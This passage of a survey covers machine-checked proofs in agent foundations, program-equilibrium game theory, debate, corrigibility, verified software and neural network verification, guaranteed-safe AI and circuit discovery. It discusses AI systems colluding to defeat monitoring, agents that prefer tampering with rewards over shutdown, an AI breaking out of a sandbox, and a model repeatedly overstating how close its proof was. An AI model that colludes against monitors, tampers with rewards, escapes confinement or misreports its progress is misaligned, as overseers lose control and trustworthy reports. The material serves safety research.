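They also tried to prove the conjecture with three choices of *G* that are available for every pair: a constant, a copy of *X* and a copy of *Y*. These have total errors of *I*(*X*; *Y*), *H*(*X* | *Y*) and *H*(*Y* | *X*), respectively. The conjecture would follow if the error of every stochastic latent were at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of the three. A reader pointed out a counterexample to this approach, in which *X* and *Y* are strings of 2*k* random bits that share their first *k*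 bits and are otherwise independent. All three functions then have an error of *k* bits, but the shared bits form a natural latent with no error. Gillen and Harwood had no good leads on a general method. They suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two, and that the problem would make a good test case.

### The Lean proof

Seven months later Lorell had a proof, after spending about a month trying different ways of using leading language models for autoformalization and for proving statements in Lean. The theorem holds with *C* = 1771 for all pairs of variables that take finitely many values.

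Lorell didn't write the argument out in ordinary prose, so readers had only the Lean version. One reader had written their own statement of the conjecture in Lean before Lorell's announcement, without AI. A short piece of connecting code derived that statement from Lorell's theorem, and the result passed comparator, the strictest of Lean's checks. This is good evidence that Lorell proved the intended conjecture, because the two statements were written independently.

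A factor of 1771 is too large for many uses. If the stochastic error is a thousandth of a bit, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 1.8 bits. This bound is useless for two yes-or-no observations, since a constant *G* never has an error above one bit. The proof established that a universal constant exists, and other people then used language models to reduce it. Anthropic's Fable soon lowered it to 698. Further work lowered it to 517, then to 96, and then below 7, which guarantees an error below 0.007 bits in the same example.

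Others looked for a lower bound on *C*, which needs only one example in which every deterministic latent does badly compared with some stochastic one. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the worst ratio was about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found. A Lean proof then showed that *C* must be at least 1.948, and later work raised this bound above 2. The results of the long numerical searches had correctly supported the conjecture, but the searches had missed the worst cases.

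Another contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are. After announcing it, the contributor noticed that it covered only a weaker kind of redundancy, in which all the observations but one together reveal the latent, whereas the intended kind requires each single observation to reveal it. Lean reported no error because the weaker theorem was also true. The contributor then extended the proof to cover both kinds.

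It is less clear what researchers learned from the proof. Lorell admitted to not having studied it carefully, and described this as both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean. The hope was that a simpler proof would follow and bring some insight. If the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that reveal little about why the conjecture holds. One participant who had spent many tokens on the problem didn't consider it particularly important for the wider research on natural abstractions. That assessment differs greatly from the expectations of August 2025, although Lorell's theorem does remove the obstacle that Wentworth and Lorell described then.

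It is also hard to tell from this case how often the method works. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the conjecture. The output claimed a similar result with a large constant, so the researcher asked for a formal version. The researcher gave up after another week, during which Fable repeatedly gave estimates of only a couple more sessions. Someone else had regularly used leftover computing allowance to run models on the problem, without success. Both failures became public only because the two people mentioned them when congratulating Lorell. People seldom announce that a model has failed to prove something, so there may be many similar unreported attempts on other conjectures about agents.

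One checked proof is enough to show that language models can help settle a conjecture in agent foundations after specialists have failed, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on the next conjecture would need to know the success rate. Google DeepMind's test on the Erdős problems allows a better estimate of that rate for its own agent, because Tsoukalas and colleagues reported how many problems the agent attempted as well as the nine it solved. Nobody has published a comparable count for agent foundations.

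### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

The theorem limits the sum of the errors, so *G* can have a larger mediation error than *V* if its redundancy errors are small enough, or the reverse. One participant wanted a stronger version, in which *G*'s mediation error is no larger than *V*'s and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times *V*'s. Another reader asked Claude Opus 5 whether this version holds, and it found a family of counterexamples simple enough to check by hand.

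Let *X* be a fair coin flip, and let *Y* be a copy of *X* that is wrong one time in ten. Let *V* reveal *X* one time in ten and otherwise be blank. Given *Y*, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about *X* remain, so *X* and *Y* share the other 0.531 of *X*'s one bit. When *V* is blank, *X* and *Y* still share all 0.531 bits, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478. When *V* reveals *X*, it removes the 0.469 bits of uncertainty that remained given *Y*, so one redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469, or 0.047. The other redundancy error is zero, because *Y* adds no information about *V* once *X* is known.

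| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| *G* = *X* | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| *G* constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

This example does not contradict the original conjecture, because *G* = *X* has a smaller total error than *V*. The stronger version rules out a constant *G*, whose mediation error of 0.531 is higher than *V*'s.

Every *G* that isn't constant has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits. The four possible outcomes can be placed at the corners of a square, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, where the first digit is *X* and the second is *Y*. Neighbouring corners then share a value of *X* or a value of *Y*. If *G* differs between 00 and 01, knowing that *X* is 0 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about *G*. Since *X* is 0 half the time, this adds 0.234 bits to the total error. The other three sides work in the same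 way. If *G* changes on one side of the square, it must change on at least one more to get back to its starting value, which brings the total to at least 0.469 bits.

The best permitted *G* therefore has ten times the redundancy error of *V*. If *V* revealed *X* one time in a hundred, the ratio would be 100, so no constant factor can work for every case. *V* is in effect a random choice between two functions, *X* and a constant function, so its errors are weighted averages of theirs, which a single function can't achieve.

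The failure is also narrow, because the constant would qualify, with no redundancy error, if *G*'s mediation error could exceed *V*'s by 0.054 bits. The participant who had proposed the stronger version accepted the counterexample and began work on a weaker form. A few lines of arithmetic had ruled out one version of the conjecture and shown how to change it, which was more guidance than anyone had yet reported from the long proof.

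### Programs that prove things about each other

Some questions about agents need no search because a short calculation always gives the answer. The main example concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. When two CliqueBots play, neither gains by defecting, but CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it by even a single space.

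*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, studied programs that choose their move based on what their opponent will do instead of how its code is written. One of these programs, FairBot, searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. This looks circular when FairBot plays against itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will.

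Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The system can prove from FairBot's code that if *P* is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes *P* true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The argument also works for two FairBots written by different people with different code.

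This reasoning belongs to provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. It gives a mechanical way to work out the result of any match between programs whose decisions depend only on what is provable. The calculation proceeds in levels. At level 0, every claim that a statement is provable counts as true. At each later level, such a claim counts as true only if the statement held at every lower level. After a finite number of levels, the programs' choices stop changing. These final choices are what the programs actually do, assuming that the proof system proves only true statements.

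| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because the claim that its opponent provably cooperates counts as true there. The opponent defects at level 0, so at level 1 the claim is false and FairBot defects. PrudentBot, also from the 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can also prove, assuming the proof system is consistent, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against programs that cooperate with everyone, but it still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

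These programs are idealised, because they can search through infinitely many proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that could run on a real computer. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than a fixed length *k*, that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues had already shown that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, using a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the length of proofs.

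Duclaux and colleagues put this theory into Lean. They also settled the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The Lean kernel has checked every result they report. Where an answer depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, the checked theorem states that dependence. They believe theirs is the first formal version of the theory for programs with limited resources. ModalAgents, a 2026 project by Berns, covers the programs with unlimited resources from the 2014 paper.

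Cooperation between AI systems isn't always desirable. Safety methods that have one system criticise or monitor another fail if the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues model such collusion as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other, such as when one can question another but can't read its code. In their simulations, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more, so a developer might reduce collusion by limiting what the systems can learn about each other. This suggestion may not apply to today's language models, which don't decide whether to collude by searching for proofs about each other's weights.

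### Debate and corrigibility

Debate is one of the safety methods that collusion could undermine. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about how little human judgement such a debate could need. Suppose an AI system drafts a long contract and justifies it in 10,000 steps. A person could assess any one of the steps, but checking them all would take too long. In a debate, one system presents the whole argument and its opponent picks a step to challenge. An honest opponent can point to a mistake if there is one, and any challenge will fail if every step is sound. The person has to judge only one step in either case.

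The formal version represents human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. A debate protocol succeeds if the honest side wins with a probability fixed above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side must also finish its part in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, the number of questions for the human stays constant however long the argument is, even when the human's answers are partly random. They formalised the main theorem for this random case in Lean 4, primarily to learn the language, so a machine-checked theorem about an alignment method has existed since 2023. A follow-up, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols that need only one AI system.

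The theorem applies to a real debate only if people behave enough like the oracle. When the oracle is random, its answers are independent, so asking again and taking the majority removes most errors. But people who share a misconception would give the same wrong answer every time. The AI systems must also be able to break their reasoning into steps that careful people could judge correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. Testing whether it holds requires experiments with people and models.

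Other formal work covers the classical theory of rational agents. *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper on an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, cites a 2026 Lean formalisation of Aumann's agreement theorem by Chen, Eltschig and colleagues. The theorem states that two people who start with the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Nobody appears to have published Lean versions of the main results on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them.

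The same seems to be true of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, although the field does have theorems in ordinary mathematical writing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, considers agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. One action shuts the agent down and gives it zero reward from then on. Another tampers with the rewards, replacing all future ones with a constant more than twice as large as any the agent could normally receive. An agent that maximises only its total reward will therefore prefer tampering to doing its job. The paper concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of the standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of this kind. The definitions are already exact, so a result like this would be a reasonable target for autoformalization.

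Some arguments about shutdown are not ready to be machine-checked. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, and placing the shutdown button where the system can reach it only by breaking out of a sandbox. The paper offers an "informal theorem" that developers who do this will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. Its one-sentence proof assumes that any system capable of serious harm could also break out, that developers would first have built a weaker system that could do so, that this weaker system would have pressed the button at once, and that the developers would then have stopped building stronger ones. A proof assistant could quickly confirm that the conclusion follows from these four assumptions, but it could not check the assumptions themselves, which concern how quickly capabilities grow, what goals a trained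 system actually has and whether a company would stop after a warning. The paper discusses how each of them could fail.

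## Proofs that software and neural networks meet a stated requirement

Once a programmer has written down what a program must do, a tool can automatically generate the formulas that need a proof, and software yields thousands of them. Researchers produce conjectures about agents one at a time, after arguing over the definitions.

### From a program to a formula

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller on request, up to a daily limit. The function below, in the programming language Dafny, decides the size of each dose:

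```dafny
method Limit(limit: int, given: int, request: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires 0 <= given <= limit && 0 <= request
  ensures 0 <= dose && given + dose <= limit
{
  if request <= limit - given { dose := request; }
  else { dose := limit - given; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the function runs. Here the total given so far must lie between zero and the limit, and the request can't be negative. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function must make true. The dose can't be negative or take the total past the limit.

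Dafny works backwards from the postcondition. It replaces `dose` with the expression the program assigns to it, which gives one formula for each branch of the `if`.

| Branch | Dafny may assume | Dafny must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The request fits | request ≤ limit − given | 0 ≤ request, and given + request ≤ limit |
| The request is too large | request > limit − given | 0 ≤ limit − given, and given + (limit − given) ≤ limit |

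Dafny may also assume the precondition in both branches. These formulas are the function's verification conditions, and each takes a line of algebra to prove.

The proof that 0 ≤ limit − given depends on the precondition. Suppose a doctor lowers the limit from 12 units to 10 after the pump has already given 12. The remaining allowance is then −2, and the function returns a dose of −2. A C version with 32-bit unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, would be worse, because 10 − 12 wraps round to 4,294,967,294 and the pump would allow practically any request. Dafny would expose the fault, because it requires a proof of the precondition wherever the program calls the function. But a proof about ideal whole numbers wouldn't cover a C program whose numbers wrap.

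Verifying a loop takes more input from the programmer. Suppose the pump computes `given` by adding up a log of the day's doses. Dafny can't work backwards through every pass of the loop, because the number of entries in the log isn't fixed in advance. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. Dafny then has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the right total at the end of the log. If the invariant leaves out a necessary fact, one of these proofs will fail even if the program is correct.

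Dafny passes its formulas to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for statements about arithmetic, arrays and similar data. When the solver fails, someone has to add a better invariant or an intermediate step. An AI system can search for these additions by proposing one, reading the error message and trying again. The solver has to prove each addition too, so a wrong one does little harm, and the finished proof doesn't have to be readable.

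People still have to read the specification, because a limiter that always returns zero would satisfy the one above and give the patient no painkiller. An extra `ensures` line could require the dose to equal the request whenever the request is within the limit. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on AI-written verified code, lists checks for postconditions that are missing or trivially true, and for commands that skip the proof.

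### Results on ordinary software

*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. Benchmarks differ in how much of this the AI must write. DafnyBench supplies the code and specifications of 782 programs, and the AI must add only the missing hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus completed 68% of the programs when the benchmark came out. By June 2026, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed 725 of them, or 92.7%, as its developers report in *AxDafny* (2026).

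In another benchmark, vericoding, the AI receives a specification and must write both the program and the proof. It has more than 12,000 problems in three languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the share of problems that at least one leading model solved: 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best single model in Verus and Lean, with 30.9% and 17.9%. In Dafny and Verus, an SMT solver constructs much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to construct more of it itself. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the Lean proofs that AI systems have since produced in mathematics suggest that current models would do much better.

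Models write correct programs more easily than they prove them correct. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems with a program that passed its tests rose quickly towards 100% as the AI made more attempts, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly. A proof can also show that a program meets the wrong specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of 161 Lean tasks, one AI agent produced certified solutions to about 92% of the tasks, but only about 35% passed the audit end to end.

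Most benchmark problems are also self-contained, whereas a proof about real software depends on definitions and lemmas elsewhere in the same project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proofs with such dependencies, using 500 tasks from open-source Lean projects.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, is a larger test of the same ability. The company used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean, and to prove each translation correct. A tool called rocq-dove automatically generated the specification for each translation from the Rocq original. For each statement, an AI agent wrote a Lean version, another tool converted it back into Rocq, and the agent proved in Rocq that the result was equivalent to the original.

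Under rocq-dove's definition, two statements are equivalent only if their parts correspond, so two provable statements are not automatically equivalent. If they were, "true" would be a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" as soon as someone had proved the compiler correct.

The models translated 1,237 statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very difficult ones, and the models then completed the other 33, which depended on those six. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and a model that tried to translate more than nine dependencies at once never succeeded. Theorem Labs solved this by giving the models already verified dependencies, so each task covered only one new statement. Most statements with fewer than 17 lines of new code were easy, but most longer ones were still hard.

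Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years of work for the same result, which makes the AI over 350 times faster at verification. This speedup is a rough figure because it extrapolates from the speed of earlier verification projects, and the 15 hours exclude the time people spent building rocq-dove. The method also needs existing code to compare with, so it suits translation, optimisation and refactoring, where the new code must behave like the old code. It does not suit a new safety monitor, which has no older version that defines correct behaviour.

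Generating the formulas can be a bottleneck too. Dafny's users have to trust its formula generator and its solver, whereas a generator inside Lean can produce proofs that Lean's kernel checks. In June 2026 Lean's developers acknowledged that generating these formulas inside proof assistants had not yet scaled.

### The software around an AI system

Developers rely on much of the ordinary software in an AI system to keep agents under control. They could prove theorems about this software that, like the theorem about the spending guard, would hold whatever the neural network does. For a sandbox, which confines the programs an agent runs, the theorem could be that no sequence of instructions lets those programs change files outside an assigned folder. For a permission system, it could be that no email is sent without the user's approval. For monitoring code, it could be that every action is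 logged before it takes effect and that the agent can't change the monitor's settings.

When one language model monitors another by judging whether each action looks suspicious, a proof can guarantee that every action reaches the monitor, but not that the monitor's judgement is right.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes verified software components that withstood sustained red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The components included the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. The tests took place on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

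The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labor required. In a survey of projects such as seL4, Theorem Labs found a median of about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, a sandbox of 100,000 lines would take one person 39 years. If AI systems can write most of the proofs, developers could verify much more of the software used to confine AI systems.

### Following numbers through a neural network

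A proof about a sandbox assumes that the network inside could make any request. To prove something about the network's output, a verifier must track ranges of numbers through each layer.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

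The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds a range for each part and adds the ranges. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*), so this method proves only that *y* is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because *x* and −*x* can't both be positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases at *x* = 0 recovers the missing fact. When *x* is at least 0, the second ReLU is zero and *y* = *x*. When *x* is at most 0, the first ReLU is zero and *y* = −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1.

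Splitting on a ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 10 such ReLUs give 1,024 cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of these cases. They compute a quick bound first, split only where it is too loose, and repeat the process on each part.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When a verifier adds these two linear bounds, the *x* terms cancel, which proves *y* ≤ 1 without splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines such bounds with branch and bound. In deeper networks, the bounds usually get looser with each layer, so the verifier still has to split.

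The competition gives a good picture of what verifiers can attempt. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were eleven, and the problems covered 553 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of the 2026 problems were:

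| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The drone settles towards its target from a given set of states |
| Classify sentences for a chatbot's safety filter | about 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules in given situations |
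| Classify small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value alters the label |
| Classify photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't alter the label |

VGG-16 was the largest network, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had over a thousand times as many parameters. A network's design can also make it hard to verify. The vision transformers are closer in design to a language model, but they are tiny. Their designers used very few layers and replaced a standard component because transformers are so hard to verify. The resulting networks label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

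A verifier can fail to reach an answer even on networks that developers train to be easy to verify. One of the 2026 problem sets came from a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 tasks. The timeout rate was highest for one network, at 14%. That network labelled 85% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% that the label was correct and would stay correct under small changes to the image.

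Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months, with Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, doing most of the work. AI can therefore help to build verifiers as well as search for proofs, but bugs in a verifier matter more than bugs in a Lean tactic. A team that claims a property is false must supply an input that violates it, which the organisers can run, but a team that claims a property is true doesn't have to supply a proof that an independent kernel can check. The organisers instead award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include networks with hidden violations to catch faulty verifiers.

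All these properties are numerical comparisons, and most concern a small region around a known example. Nobody can state honesty in that form. Interpretability researchers have used circuits to prove bounds on a network's accuracy, but only for very small models.

The drone problem is different because its property covers behaviour over time. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must fall at every step until the system reaches its target. If a controller halves the distance to the target every second, the square of the distance falls to a quarter of its previous value each second, so it can serve as the Lyapunov function. For a complicated controller, developers can train a second network to act as the function and use a verifier to check that its value always falls. Ammann describes such certificates as a promising alternative to direct proofs because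 checking one takes far less work than finding it.

However, the equations of a real drone's flight involve functions that many verifiers handle badly, so the team that proposed the problem trained another small network to approximate the drone's motion. The theorem applies to this approximation, and the verifier can't check how well the approximation matches a real drone.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

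Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should rely on a powerful AI's products only if each comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets human requirements. The AI could find both the product and the proof, and people would need to trust only the requirements and a small checker.

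David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, as in Ammann's example of an upper limit on the chance of harm, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

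The Dafny function for the painkiller pump limits the total dose, but the patient's safety depends on the level of the drug in the body, which the world model describes. Suppose the pump gives at most 5 units an hour and the body removes half of the drug each hour. If the level is now at most 10 units, an hour later it is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10. So if the patient starts with none of the drug, the level never exceeds 10.

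This proof is correct, but a patient with weak kidneys might remove only a fifth of the drug each hour. The level could then climb towards 25 units, where the body removes 5 units an hour, as much as the pump adds.

Andrew Dickson raises this kind of problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof gives certainty about a mathematical model, but no proof can guarantee that the world model and the specification match reality. Dickson considers the gap between model and reality especially wide for the most serious threats from AI, such as an engineered virus. Nobody can model the human body precisely enough to prove what a new molecule will do to it, which is why companies still test new drugs on people.

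Supporters can put uncertainty into the world model. If the model covers every patient who removes at least a fifth of the drug each hour, the pump can give only 2 units an hour, since 10 × 4/5 + 2 = 10. This is safe for both patients, but the healthy one gets less pain relief than necessary, and a patient who removes only a tenth each hour is still at risk. Widening the model to cover more patients makes the guarantee more reliable but the pump less useful.

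Omohundro also replied to Dickson directly, accepting that moving to provably safe technology would be very hard and might involve great loss of life, but arguing that stronger adversaries and better mathematical AI could soon change both the need for formal methods and their cost. The aim was to design new systems so that people can verify their safety, which also avoids some of the limits on what can be proved about arbitrary programs.

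In practice, this means starting with bounded domains that engineers already model well, such as chips and electricity grids. Ammann describes a design for such systems with a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the world model. For example, a drug pump with this design can stop if a patient's drug level rises faster than the model allows.

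This answer works well for the pump, because stopping is usually safe and the pump's sensors measure the quantity that matters. It works much less well for a general-purpose assistant, which can discuss any subject and whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. Guaranteed-safe AI can therefore still be useful in engineering, but Dickson's objection is a strong reason to doubt that the method could cover all the uses of today's language models.

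### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, has recently made a similar shift towards narrower targets. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, set it up in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

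ARIA first dropped a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an interview that general AI models would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. It then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

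Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the plan aims instead to make society more resilient by securing the systems it relies on.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for the kind of software and hardware companies use. The projects range from containing AI agents to verifying code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their goals as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA is also accepting proposals on a rolling basis for a small number of further projects.

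The programme still works on world models, and its theorists are trying to create a common language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists work on certifying AI agents as active, although a project by Vanessa Kosoy on a mathematical theory of safe learning agents has closed. Ammann also wants tools that help people write and audit specifications, because as AI takes over the proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

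The programme ends in late 2027, and its plan doesn't specify how much AI can help. Ammann writes that this still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are, and the programme is monitoring whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A kernel can reject a bad proof from a misaligned AI, but people would have to notice any convenient gap in a specification that the same AI had helped them write.

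## Experiments in finding and testing circuits inside neural networks

A verifier can prove that a network's output stays within a range without showing how the network computes it. Interpretability researchers try to explain the computation, often by proposing that a particular circuit produces one of the network's behaviours. Because they can score these proposals, a computer can search for a good one.

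### Circuits as a search problem

Researchers treat a network's computation as a graph. The nodes are components such as neurons or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). An edge runs from one component to another that uses its output. A circuit is a subgraph, defined by the edges it keeps. To score a circuit, researchers ablate all the other edges, replacing the values they carry with values that hold no information about the current input, and compare the network's output with its original output.

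Each edge is either in a circuit or out of it, so a graph with 40 edges has 2⁴⁰ possible circuits, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that scored a million circuits a second would need 13 days to try them all. With 60 edges, it would need more than 36,000 years. Researchers represent even GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, as a graph with about 32,000 edges.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) used a greedy search. The algorithm starts with the whole graph, works backwards from the output and ablates each edge in turn. If the output barely changes, it removes that edge permanently. One test used sentences like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 32. The algorithm kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

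Later methods can handle much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge a setting between 0 and 1 and adjusted them all together by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found circuits that used less than 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model on the task. The number of candidate circuits is therefore no longer the main obstacle to finding one with a high score, though it is much harder to know what the score means.

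The score depends on what replaces the ablated values. Suppose a neuron always outputs about 5, and later neurons rely on this as a constant. Setting it to zero ruins the network's output, so the neuron seems to be part of the mechanism even though it carries no information about the input. Setting it to its average value avoids this mistake, but setting several neurons to their averages at once may put the network in a state that it never reaches on a real input.

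*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests covered how well each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had written into a model's weights passed, as expected, but those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

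### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score doesn't identify a single mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
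| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ |
| *v*₆ | always 0 |

The two identical pairs cancel out, so the network always outputs *x*₂. Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 give the right output on every input. Five of these 16 are minimal, meaning that removing any component or group of components breaks them. One is *v*₁ alone, and the other four each combine *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅. The circuit *v*₁ copies *x*₂, while those four use a different algorithm, computing *x*₁ XOR *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which also equals *x*₂.

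A greedy search finds none of the five. It can drop *v*₆, but removing any one of the remaining components changes the output, so it stops with five components when one would be enough. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found a similar problem with the criteria from a well-known study of GPT-2 Small. A circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal by those definitions can contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three criteria.

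In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for it inside the network. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit several different parts of it.

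Choosing the smallest circuit would narrow the options, but a network doesn't have to rely on its smallest circuit. In the toy network, all six components run at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if people only want to predict or control a network. A developer who wants to know whether a model is honest for the right reasons needs a unique explanation more, because two circuits that agree on every test could behave differently on new inputs.

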